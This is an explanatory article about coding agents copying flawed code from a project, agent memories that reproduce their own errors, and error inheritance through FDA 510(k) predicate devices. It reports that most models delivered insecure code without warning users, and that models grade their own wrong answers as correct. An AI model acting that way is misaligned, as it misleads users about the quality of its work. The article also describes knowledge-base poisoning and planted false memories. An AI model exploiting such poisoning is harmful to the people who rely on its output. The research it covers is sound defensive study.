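The researchers also varied one sentence of the instructions. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. In the web tasks, it doubled GLM 5.3's loss with insecure neighbours from 4.5 to 9.0 points, but also increased all three models' gains from secure ones.

A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder to follow good security practice each narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. In the web tasks, the warning removed Opus 5's loss and reduced GLM 5.3's, but it didn't help Sol. Models also gained less from secure neighbouring code when given the warning than when told to follow the project's style. Sun and colleagues conclude that caution makes agents rely less on existing code in general, whether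 it is good or bad.

The general reminder seems to have fewer downsides. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised Sol's success rate from 91% to 100% with secure code and from 42% to 68% with insecure code. It also made new web applications considerably more secure when there were no neighbours, so it is worth including whatever the state of the project.

*Comment Traps* (2025) found that the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor produced more defective code when they were shown defective code, even though it had been "commented out", meaning marked so that the computer skips it. Telling the assistants to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

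### Agents can often name the flaw

Agents often copy flaws they can recognise. Sun and colleagues took insecure C and C++ code written by three models and asked each model two questions about its own code, in separate branches of the conversation. The models named the specific flaw 69.9% of the time when asked whether the code contained any bugs. When asked why they had written it that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project that had a similar flaw.

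The five models rarely mentioned security problems in their code unless someone asked. Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of the cases where it delivered insecure code, and Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. The other three never warned the user.

A model's stated reason may not be the real one, as GPT-4o's habit of citing a precedent showed. But the agents' explanations are more believable here because the experiment had already established that the existing code changed what they wrote.

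The recognition rate is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't have the models review secure code in the same way. A model that reported a missing bounds check in every function would catch all the real cases but also raise many false alarms. The researchers also didn't test whether a model would repair the flaws it identified. If it repaired every one, a review would cut 50 flawed functions to about 15, making it a useful step that takes little effort.

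Older models show a similar gap between writing and reviewing code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked models to review code that a mathematical check had proved flawed. The models identified 70 of 89 flaws in their own code. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the checking tool.

One possible reason is that the two tasks direct attention differently. An agent completing a function searches for a solution, and a similar function nearby looks like one. An agent asked to find bugs looks for what is missing, much as a colleague's comment helped human reviewers find a kind of bug they usually overlook.

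### Closer matches have more influence

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four older models coding requests along with examples from a case base that held both secure and flawed functions. The share of new code that was flawed rose from 28% when the similarity between example and request was below 0.2 to 53% when it was 0.8 or higher.

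More faithful copying could explain the rise, but the closest examples were also flawed more often (42%, compared with 8% of the least similar ones), so the rise can't be attributed to similarity alone.

The experiment on refund decisions gives clearer support, since DeepSeek followed recorded outcomes far more when the precedents were near-copies of the request. Good examples also help mainly when the new task is similar. In Guo, Patir and colleagues' *PRECEPT* (2026), three coding agents fixed a security flaw in their own code and then, in the same conversation, did another task prone to the same kind of flaw. When the new task was a variant of the first, they wrote the flaw in 13.9% of attempts, compared with 36.7% without the earlier fix. The fix didn't help when the new task was a different problem (20.0% with it and 18.3% without).

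### Copied snippets and clones

Programmers were copying flawed code long before coding agents existed. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found at least one insecure snippet in 15% of the apps. One snippet, which turns off the check that an app is connected to the right server, appeared in 13.8% of the apps.

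All the other insecure snippets together appeared in only 3.4% of the apps, while security-related snippets that were secure appeared in as many as 5.7%. Most of the harm thus came from one extremely popular snippet, like a hub in a search system. Most apps with insecure code for server connections matched code from a question rather than an answer, so the code's presence on Stack Overflow didn't mean anyone had recommended it. A match also doesn't prove a developer copied from the site, because the app and the post may share an earlier source.

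Copying also makes flaws harder to fix, since a programmer may repair one copy and miss the others. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens et al., 2009) examined five software systems for clones, which are similar stretches of code within a project. In 724 of 1,427 groups of clones, the copies differed in more than names and fixed values. The systems' developers judged that 203 of these groups differed by accident and that 107 of those 203 contained a fault. In one faulty group, one copy checked that an object existed before using it, but another did not.

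*On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) found faults in 17% of differing clones in three Java systems, compared with about 15% in the earlier study. But the developers had changed most of these clones at the same time, and so had fixed half of the faults consistently. Some developers appear to have known where the copies were, which suggests that a record of copies would help.

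### Retrieving warnings and fixes

Retrieval can spread knowledge of how to avoid flaws as well as flawed examples. Guo and colleagues tested how specific that knowledge has to be. They gave agents different kinds of advice before a task and counted how often the resulting code worked but had the flaw being studied.

| Advice | Attempts with the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
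| All 218 principles from a published guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| Relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| The exact check this task needs | 6.9% |

Only the advice in the last two rows clearly reduced the flaw. The exact check isn't practical, because somebody would have to know about the flaw before the agent wrote the code. Guo and colleagues therefore built a library of principles that each apply to one kind of code. Their system revises the principles after an agent fails on training tasks, and keeps a revision only if it improves security in new runs without breaking much working code.

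With these libraries, 97.1–98.5% of the agents' working code for new problems was secure, up from about 80–82%. The method depends on security tests for the training tasks, so it can't learn about flaws that the tests don't cover.

*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) retrieves past flaws and their fixes before a model writes any code. One language model predicts which kinds of flaw the request might lead to. The system then searches those categories for similar cases and discards irrelevant ones. With the model Gemma4-31B, the share of code that was both correct and secure rose from 64.7% to 77.4%. An ordinary similarity search over the same cases achieved most of that gain, reaching 73.4%. Slightly less of the code worked (89.6%, down from 93.6%). Four other models had smaller gains in correct and secure code, of 4 to 8 points.

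Another approach is to revise code after a model has written it. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026), in *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, took AI-written code that an automatic checker had flagged as insecure. For each piece, they retrieved five Stack Overflow answers about similar code, along with readers' comments on security, and asked GPT-4 to revise the code. After the revisions, the checker no longer found 71.7%, 91.3% and 96.7% of the flaws in three data sets. When GPT-4 revised the third set without the retrieved discussions, the figure was only 41.2%.

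The site that supplied insecure snippets can therefore also supply the warnings, if the case base stores the comments with the code. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and an automatic checker may miss some flaws. The study also measured security without testing whether the revised code still worked. Gadey and colleagues cite a comparison on another benchmark in which the method came last of seven, with no flaws detected in 66.0% of its code, compared with 79.5% for SEEK.

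None of these three studies varied the security of the surrounding code. The remedies might work less well in a project full of insecure examples, which could counteract the retrieved advice.

### When existing code is worth following

In the web tasks, secure neighbours helped slightly more than insecure ones hurt. If the effect of mixed neighbours is proportional to the share of each kind, existing code improves the security of new code on average once about 44% of the existing code is secure (3.4 ÷ 7.8). The same calculation gives 28% for Sol and 76% for GLM 5.3. These figures are rough because the measured effects are small, but they suggest that hiding existing code from agents would often make new code less secure.

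Agents sometimes copy too little from existing code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Tiktoken, a library that splits text into pieces for language models. Tiktoken's existing code repairs certain malformed characters, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process text in chunks but left out the repair. The new code passed all 18 functional tests, so only a comparison with the existing code would have exposed the omission.

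Most maintainers also want new code to match the rest of the project. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found rules about code conventions and quality in 74.4% of the popular GitHub projects that have instruction files for agents. Agents don't reliably follow conventions without explicit guidance, according to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), which cites earlier work showing that agents' proposed changes need substantial revision to fit a project.

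But 74.0% of the instructions in Zarzycki's study give no reason. Without one, an agent can't tell whether a project's convention protects against a flaw, is a matter of taste, or is itself a mistake.

RepoNorm (He et al.) is a program that works out a project's conventions before an agent starts. It looks for counterexamples as well as supporting examples, and it doesn't count functions that share code as independent evidence. With its guidance, three models followed project rules 7% to 11% more often in relative terms. RepoNorm helps an agent find a safeguard like the one in Tiktoken, but it could also treat a mistake repeated throughout the project as a convention.

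Maintainers could ask agents to follow the project's naming and layout everywhere, but to model any code that handles memory or passwords on one reviewed function. The results with secure neighbours suggest this would help. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether one good example is enough when the project also contains several bad ones.

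## How an agent's stored mistakes return

In the security experiments, the flaws that agents copied were already in the project when they started. An agent that remembers its own work can also create faulty precedents for itself. Suppose a language model handles requests at the refund desk. It grants a late-parcel claim without opening the courier's log, then stores the request and its decision. When a similar request arrives, the search returns that case, and the agent again grants the claim without checking. It stores this decision too, so the next search returns two faulty precedents for granting the claim. The agent is carrying out the retain step of the 1994 cycle without a reliable revision step before it.

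### Similar tasks, similar answers

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed this loop in three agents, over 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third agent identifies types of attack from network traffic measurements. Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored cases and received one to four of them with each new task.

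Xiong and colleagues calculated two similarities for each task. Input similarity compares the new task with a retrieved one, for example by the cosine of their embeddings. Output similarity compares what the agent did in the two tasks. For EHRAgent, they measured this by running a plagiarism detector on the code. Output similarity rose with average input similarity, a pattern they call experience-following.

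The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied anything, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Better evidence comes from a test in which AgentDriver retrieved the same cases as before, but with correct paths in place of its own. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start. The gap then widened if the agent normally stored everything, or everything that passed a lenient check, which suggests that its errors were building up. With a strict check the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own paths than with the correct ones, perhaps because a model can more easily imitate its own accepted work.

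In another test, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's initial cases. Its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even when it stored no new cases. In that condition, new cases could not pass errors on, so the faulty initial cases must have caused the drop directly.

### What to store and what to delete

The main experiment compared four rules for storing finished tasks. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

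| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the initial cases | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what agrees with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For two of the agents, storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing new. Storing only the cases a language model approved nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but AgentDriver performed worse that way than with its initial cases alone. The last rule uses an answer key to stand in for a careful human reviewer. Real reviewers don't have one, so they would probably achieve less.

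Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting cases. One removes a case that the search has returned at most once, or not at all, in the last 200 or 300 tasks. With the strict check in place, this rule shrank the stores by 60% to 83% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The other removes a case once the search has returned it about five times, if the tasks it guided went badly on average. This rule raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.3 points when the agent knew which tasks had really gone well. When a language model judged the results instead, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points in driving and 7.6 points on network attacks.

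*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which a stored lesson gains credit when a task succeeds after its retrieval and loses credit when the task fails. Lessons with persistently bad records become candidates for deletion. But up to five lessons are retrieved for each task, so a bad lesson also lowers the credit of the others, and it takes many tasks to tell which one is bad.

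### When errors multiply

A simple rule shows why a modest improvement in checking can make a large difference. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measured result:

new faulty records per faulty record = retrievals × chance of copying × chance of storing the copy uncorrected

Suppose the search returns a faulty refund case four times, the agent copies the mistake half the time, and 60% of the copies enter the store uncorrected. Each faulty case then produces an average of 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 new ones. After ten generations, one mistake has become about 32 faulty records.

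If better checking lowers the last figure from 0.6 to 0.4, each faulty case produces 0.8 new ones, so each generation is smaller than the one before. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 faulty cases, counting the original. The error dies out even though the check still misses 40% of the copies.

Deletion limits how many times a bad case can be retrieved. If the agent deletes the case after five uses, it can still produce 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 new faulty record, which is just enough to keep the error going. Deleting it after two uses would lower this to 0.4, but the agent would then also delete good cases that happened to precede two failures. Averages can also mislead, because a hub that the search returns 40 times would produce eight faulty copies even with the better check.

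The rule assumes that the three numbers stay fixed, but in practice they change. The search returns only a few cases, so copies eventually displace one another and growth slows. Early on, though, copies may reinforce one another, because a model given three wrong cases may be more likely to follow them than a model given one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured something close to this. An agent answered a question about an invented company 150 times. Its store began with ten records, nine of which gave the same wrong figure. Each time, the agent saw eight records drawn at random and added its answer to the store, from which nothing was removed.

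The agent was more likely to answer wrongly when it saw more false records, and the runs tended towards extremes. Of the first 15 runs, eight ended with at most 31% false records, six with 94% or more, and one with 51%. At each step the agent draws on eight records and adds one, so a false record roughly keeps its share of the store if the agent copies it one in every eight times it sees it. In a version with real facts, such as the names of capital cities, this threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would tend to rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

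The timing of corrections also mattered. Without corrections, 47% of runs ended with mostly false records. A fixed number of verified answers reduced that share to 40% when they came late, 33% when they were spread out, and 20% when they came early.

Checking answers for consistency did harm, as Wilson's editing rule can. When the agent stored only answers that agreed with the majority of its records, about 99% of those records ended up false, whichever model it used.

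These runs exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the agent couldn't have known the invented company's figure and so had good reason to believe nine records out of ten. With the real facts, when all the stored records gave the same false answer, the agent copied it less often if the model was more likely to know the right one already. The runs also drew records at random, while an ordinary search ranks them by similarity. In one condition, ranking by similarity changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

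### When the agent writes its own rules

Many agents also write general lessons from their stored past work, such as "a late parcel qualifies for a refund", and retrieve those lessons later. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish two ways an error can then persist. In error propagation, the agent retrieves something faulty and acts on it. In error reproduction, it also writes a new lesson containing the old error, based on the record of what it did. At the refund desk, an agent that follows the faulty rule might grant three claims without opening the log, then review those cases and conclude that such claims need no checking.

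The tests covered household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, all simulated in text, and used three language models whose weights anyone can download. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then tried new tasks. The table gives the average success rate across the nine combinations of model and task set. The first figure is calculated from the published results.

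| What the agent kept | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Full records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Full records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Full records, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Lessons did worst of the four kinds of memory, and adding them to full records usually made results worse. But every kind of memory beat no memory on average, so the paper's title overstates the findings. There were exceptions, such as Llama-4-Scout in the science experiments, which succeeded on 7.2% of tasks with both records and lessons, compared with 9.4% without memory.

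The best design also used past results to learn when to write guidance and what kind to write, so discarding the guidance may not explain its whole advantage. In a closer comparison, agents wrote guidance in the same way but stored it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. This is good evidence against keeping this kind of guidance, but it doesn't establish that agents were repeating old errors, because advice written for one task may simply fit the next one less well.

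The evidence that bad lessons produce more bad lessons is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new lessons were flagged more often when they descended from a flagged one, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. However, lessons about hard tasks will look bad even when they are correct, and so will their descendants. The researchers accept that these figures don't show cause and effect.

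They also tested the immediate effect of a wrong lesson by having GPT-5.5 write pairs of correct and incorrect rules for 30 tasks. The agent solved 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with the correct rules (about five more tasks) and 20% with the incorrect ones (one fewer). This agent had few successes to lose because it failed most tasks even without rules, so incorrect rules might lower a more capable agent's success rate further.

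*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that old lessons distort new ones. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from a stream of visual puzzles. It later solved 43.2% of test puzzles if it had been able to rewrite its earlier lessons, 50.0% if it could only add new ones, and 70.0% if it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones. It solved 76.6% when it kept the raw records instead of lessons.

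Seeing earlier lessons therefore lowered the agent's solve rate by 20 points, although it had the same puzzles to learn from. Here the old lesson affects the new one directly, instead of through the agent's actions as Wang and colleagues propose. Deletion helped here too. An agent that could see and delete old lessons, but not edit them, solved 64.0%.

In the best-known result from the same work, GPT-5.4 solved all of a set of 19 puzzles without memory, but only 52.6% of them after ten rounds of writing lessons from their correct solutions. Part of that drop could be due to chance, because the team had picked puzzles the model had just solved. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a fairer measure of the harm. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds, which is still a large drop given that the lessons were based on correct solutions to the same puzzles.

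### When memory helps

Agents with memory often do better than agents without it, and a count of copied errors leaves out those gains. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on eight sets of tasks. The agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 80.3% to 81.7% with three established memory methods, and 90.2% with the paper's own system, which links every lesson to the record it came from.

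They also counted how often memory turned a success into a failure. To account for chance failures, the team first reran the agent without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. With the linked system, it failed only 4.5%. With the established methods, it failed about as many of these tasks as in the rerun, or more, but they offset this by solving more of the tasks the agent had usually failed. Looking only at failures would miss those gains, while an average score would hide the failures.

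A language model then examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It traced 52% of them to the agent following something in its memory. In 20% of the failures the stored item was wrong, and in others the agent applied a sound lesson where it didn't belong. According to one lesson about a household task, the job was done once an object stood next to a lit lamp. The record that the lesson was based on contradicted this, but an agent that sees only the lesson can't find that out. Giving the agent access to the records cut failures due to wrong or misapplied lessons from 26 to 13.

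Access to other evidence matters for stored facts as well as stored lessons. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that planted false values in an agent's memory. The failure rate rose by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by 10 points when other records or saved images did. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values were still in memory.

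Selective storage depends on knowing which work was good, and models judge their own work poorly. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that answered factual questions and graded themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. Having a stronger model regrade Haiku's answers helped little, because the stronger model tended to misjudge the same ones. A checker that looked up outside evidence was much more accurate.

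Memory can still help when the grades are unreliable. On a test of writing database queries, an agent scored 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with a memory it graded itself. Its score rose to 56.9% when a separate check, which didn't need the correct answers, marked down stored cases that were probably wrong. About 90% of the cases the check marked down were wrong. Self-grading can work when answers that look right usually are, but it becomes risky when many wrong answers look just as good.

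Knowing the true result of a task isn't always enough either, because a good decision can fail through bad luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this by changing only the stored lesson. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could choose between a tool that had worked at least 80% of the time and one that had worked at most 70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the lesson, the failure and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

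Across 11 current models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Most of the effect came from tasks whose records didn't state that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure could have meant the better tool had broken, so avoiding it wasn't clearly a mistake. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, chose the worse tool more often when given a lesson based on bad luck, while the effect was small or absent in the three Claude and two GPT models.

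Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge a decision by what was known beforehand, the rate of bad choices fell to 7.5%. A different instruction, worded the same after successes and failures, let the model conclude that nothing needed to change, and the rate fell to 3.1%. The standard instruction after a failure asks for lessons from what went wrong, which makes the model likely to find something to blame.

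## When a precedent is withdrawn but its descendants remain

Deleting a faulty case stops the search from returning it, but the work that people or agents have based on it remains. Suppose the refund shop discovers that last spring's clerk was wrong about the keyboard, and deletes the record. By then eight other clerks have followed it. Their refunds are still in the case records, each looks like a separate decision, and the next request about a late parcel will bring up some of them. The deletion may also make the eight harder to find, because nobody can look up what they were copied from.

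Often the faulty case also stays in the store. Someone records the correction in a file that the search doesn't read, so the case keeps appearing with its old outcome.

A descendant is any case that relies on a precedent, directly or through other cases. To measure what happens to descendants, researchers need a field where every new case names its precedents and someone records which cases turned out badly. Medical devices in the United States come closest. Manufacturers chose the precedents, usually without AI, and no researcher varied those choices, so the evidence is more about inherited error in general than about retrieval.

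### How 510(k) clearance works

Most medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before selling a new device and argues that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The older device, called the predicate, is a precedent in the sense used here.

The FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out the test for comparing a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Once cleared, the new device can be a predicate for the next one, so some chains lead back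 to devices sold before May 28, 1976, when Congress created the system.

The law rules out very few predicates. A manufacturer can't use a device that the FDA has taken off the market on its own initiative, or one that a court has found to be misbranded or adulterated. But manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, and they may correct the device instead of removing it, so a recalled device usually remains a valid predicate.

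### Two studies of recalled predicates

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44.1%) relied on a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

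Manufacturers had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. One recalled descendant is enough for a predicate to count, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of the descendants were recalled. Compared with matched controls, devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.40 times as likely to later have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

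A ratio this large can still describe a fairly rare event. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, reports a 0.9% chance of a Class I recall within nine years for devices with 510(k) clearance. If the controls had that average risk, the risk for devices with a recalled predicate would be 6.40 times as high, or about 5.8%.

According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the next generation of devices was cleared. A ban on recalled predicates would not have blocked the other clearances, because those predicates had not yet been recalled when the manufacturers chose them. Those devices could only have been caught afterwards, by someone who traced the descendants of the recalled predicates.

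*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers a broader sample of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of them (11.4%) in Class I or Class II, the next most serious category. The chance of a recall was 9.31 percentage points higher for devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. The confidence interval runs from 2.84 to 15.77 points, so the increase could be modest or very large.

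Manufacturers cited such predicates for only 0.8% of the devices, or about 280, and cited predicates without any ongoing recall for 93.9%. Even if inherited flaws accounted for all 9.31 points, they would explain only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. Flaws inherited from predicates with one or two ongoing recalls, or with recalls that had already ended, could add to this number.

Everhart and colleagues looked at the newest predicate each device cited, which was 3.6 years old on average. When that predicate was older by one standard deviation, the chance of a recall was 0.78 points lower. This could be because an old precedent that people still use has had more time for its faults to show up, although slow-changing types of device may simply have both older predicates and fewer recalls. Either way, the result counts against treating age alone as a danger sign.

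Kadakia's team called for safeguards against problematic predicates, and team member Joseph Ross of Yale told Fierce Biotech that Congress would have to change the law. Everhart's team was more cautious. According to MedTech Dive, it wrote that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules.

### Why a recall may not be inherited

Related devices can fail for reasons unrelated to copying. A new infusion pump will usually have another infusion pump as its predicate, and pumps carry risks that thermometers don't. Many manufacturers also cite their own earlier products. If one factory makes both devices, a contaminated batch of parts could lead to two recalls even if the designs had nothing in common. After one recall, engineers and regulators may also look harder at similar devices and find faults they would otherwise have missed.

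Recall rates for the riskiest devices show how much the kind of device could matter. These devices generally need premarket approval, a more demanding process in which the manufacturer must present evidence for the device itself instead of relying on a predicate. In the 2008–2017 study, 5.8% of devices approved this way had a Class I recall within nine years, matching the rough estimate above for devices with recalled predicates. None of that excess can come from a predicate. Matched controls remove part of this problem, but two devices of the same type can still differ in how dangerous a fault would be or in how carefully their makers look for one.

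A recall can also result from something that happened after clearance. A critic quoted by RAPS (2023), an organization for regulatory professionals, objected that a manufacturer may have changed the product later, or that nobody could have foreseen the circumstances. The FDA distinguishes faults in design, manufacturing and labelling, and gives the example of a catheter whose tip breaks. If the chosen material was too weak, a descendant made of the same material probably has the same weakness, but if a change in the factory caused the breaks, a descendant made elsewhere may be sound.

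Researchers could test inheritance more directly by comparing why the predicate and its descendant were recalled, because a ratio of recall rates can't show whether the causes were the same. If both had batteries that overheated, and pairs of unrelated pumps from the same period rarely shared a cause, copying would be a much better explanation.

### The metal-on-metal hip

Individual lineages also show what passes from one device to the next. The best known is that of hip implants in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), which summarizes a commentary by Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, patients with these implants needed repair surgery at least four times as often as patients with traditional ones. The metal could also release chromium ions into the blood.

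The FDA classed metal-on-metal hip implants as high-risk, but manufacturers could sell them without clinical trials because they were substantially equivalent to earlier devices. Ardaugh and his co-authors traced the ancestry of one, the ASR, which its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010. The chain led back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, which surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed. Redberg pointed out that some of the original devices had been recalled or withdrawn from the market, yet clearances that relied on them still stood.

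Here the ancestor and the descendant shared a basic design choice and both did badly, which is better evidence of inheritance than a recall ratio. But this is only one lineage, and the researchers chose it because it had ended in failure. A lineage of successful hip implants might contain just as many withdrawn ancestors.

The hip may also have failed partly because small changes accumulated over many successive devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* names this "predicate creep" as one cause of the hip failures and of failures in surgical mesh. Each new device differs slightly from its predicate, perhaps in its material or in the part of the body it treats, and each difference is small enough to pass.

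Cosine similarity, a measure used in search, shows how quickly small differences can add up. Two vectors 10 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.985, which almost anyone would accept as a close match. After nine such steps in the same direction, the last vector is at a right angle to the first, and their similarity is zero. Each device in such a chain closely resembles the one before it, but the evidence that supported the first doesn't apply to the last.

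So a descendant can have a flaw that no ancestor had and still reach patients, because its ancestry exempted it from testing. Surgical mesh, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, shows how little evidence a chain may start with. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* lists 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, including Mersilene Mesh, with 183. Two dated from before 1976, so the FDA's website has no data on their safety. Six had no summary in the FDA's database, although the law requires one. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and contained no clinical data. The manufacturers may have had better evidence in their files, but nobody outside could check it.

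### Advice on choosing a predicate

In its 2023 draft, the FDA recommends choosing a predicate with well-established test methods, a record of performing as expected, no unresolved safety problems in its design or use, and no design-related recall. For example, a manufacturer planning an infusion pump should search the FDA's injury reports and choose another predicate if one candidate has had many battery failures that seriously injured people.

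When every suitable predicate has a known problem, the FDA asks the manufacturer to explain how the new device deals with it. That seems better than a flat ban on such predicates, because a well-understood fault that engineers have fixed may be less dangerous than one nobody has noticed.

Earlier, in 2018, the FDA considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It dropped the idea after public comments, reasoning that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, while newer software may be better protected against attacks. Everhart and colleagues' result on age fits this reasoning.

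The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. In December 2023, BioWorld reported that the industry thought it went too far. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed it as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and on surgical robots.

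All four recommendations apply when a manufacturer chooses a predicate, so they can't help when the recall comes after the new device is in use, as it did in most of the recalled lineages that Kadakia and colleagues found.

### AI devices and their predicates

AI-enabled devices go through the same process, and their generations are short. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 that the FDA authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 had 510(k) clearance, and 155 of those had an identifiable main predicate. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a lineage goes through five generations in about 11 years.

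The 155 devices relied on 141 different main predicates. Fourteen of those served more than one device, which means each of the 14 served exactly two, so no single predicate dominated the year. One year of clearances can't establish Almarie and colleagues' conclusion that most predicates serve a single later device, because a predicate that one manufacturer cites once every year would appear to serve only one device in each year's count.

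More than a third of the 141 predicates contained no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, an earlier review, found that the task also often changed along the chains in radiology, and raised safety concerns about this. For example, a program that outlines organs might become the predicate for one that flags possible tumours. The second program could inherit a fault in how the first handles image files, but the first program's accuracy on organs would be little evidence of how well the second detects tumours. Almarie and colleagues expect these mixed chains of predicates to make safety problems harder to trace across related products.

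There have been few recalls so far. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports 43 recalls among 903 AI devices, half of them within 1.2 years of authorization. That is early enough for many manufacturers to learn of a recall before they cite the device. But a quarter of the recalls came more than 2.9 years after authorization, and most of the new devices in the 2024 group had cited their predicates before that point. Late recalls are probably more common than these figures suggest, since many of the 903 devices were too new to have had one.

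### Searching for predicates with AI

AI tools now help manufacturers search for predicates. One of them, the 510(k) Predicate Finder, takes a description of a new device, scores earlier clearances by similarity, retrieves warning signs from the FDA's recall and injury-report databases, and drafts an argument for substantial equivalence. Its makers advertise an average analysis time of five minutes.

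Showing recalls next to each match improves on a search that ranks by similarity alone, and it makes the FDA's recommended checks much easier. But the same program finds the predicate and writes the case for it, so a manufacturer in a hurry could skip checking whether the new device shares the old one's fault. The advertised features don't show that such tools lead to safer predicates, so published tests of how they change manufacturers' choices would be useful.

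*FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) describes a website that finds authorized AI devices by comparing a user's query with features that a language model has extracted from their authorization summaries. The site is mainly for healthcare providers looking for a device, though its creators hope developers will use it too. A summary describes a device as it was when the FDA authorized it, so a search that relied on summaries alone could return a recalled device with no indication of the recall.

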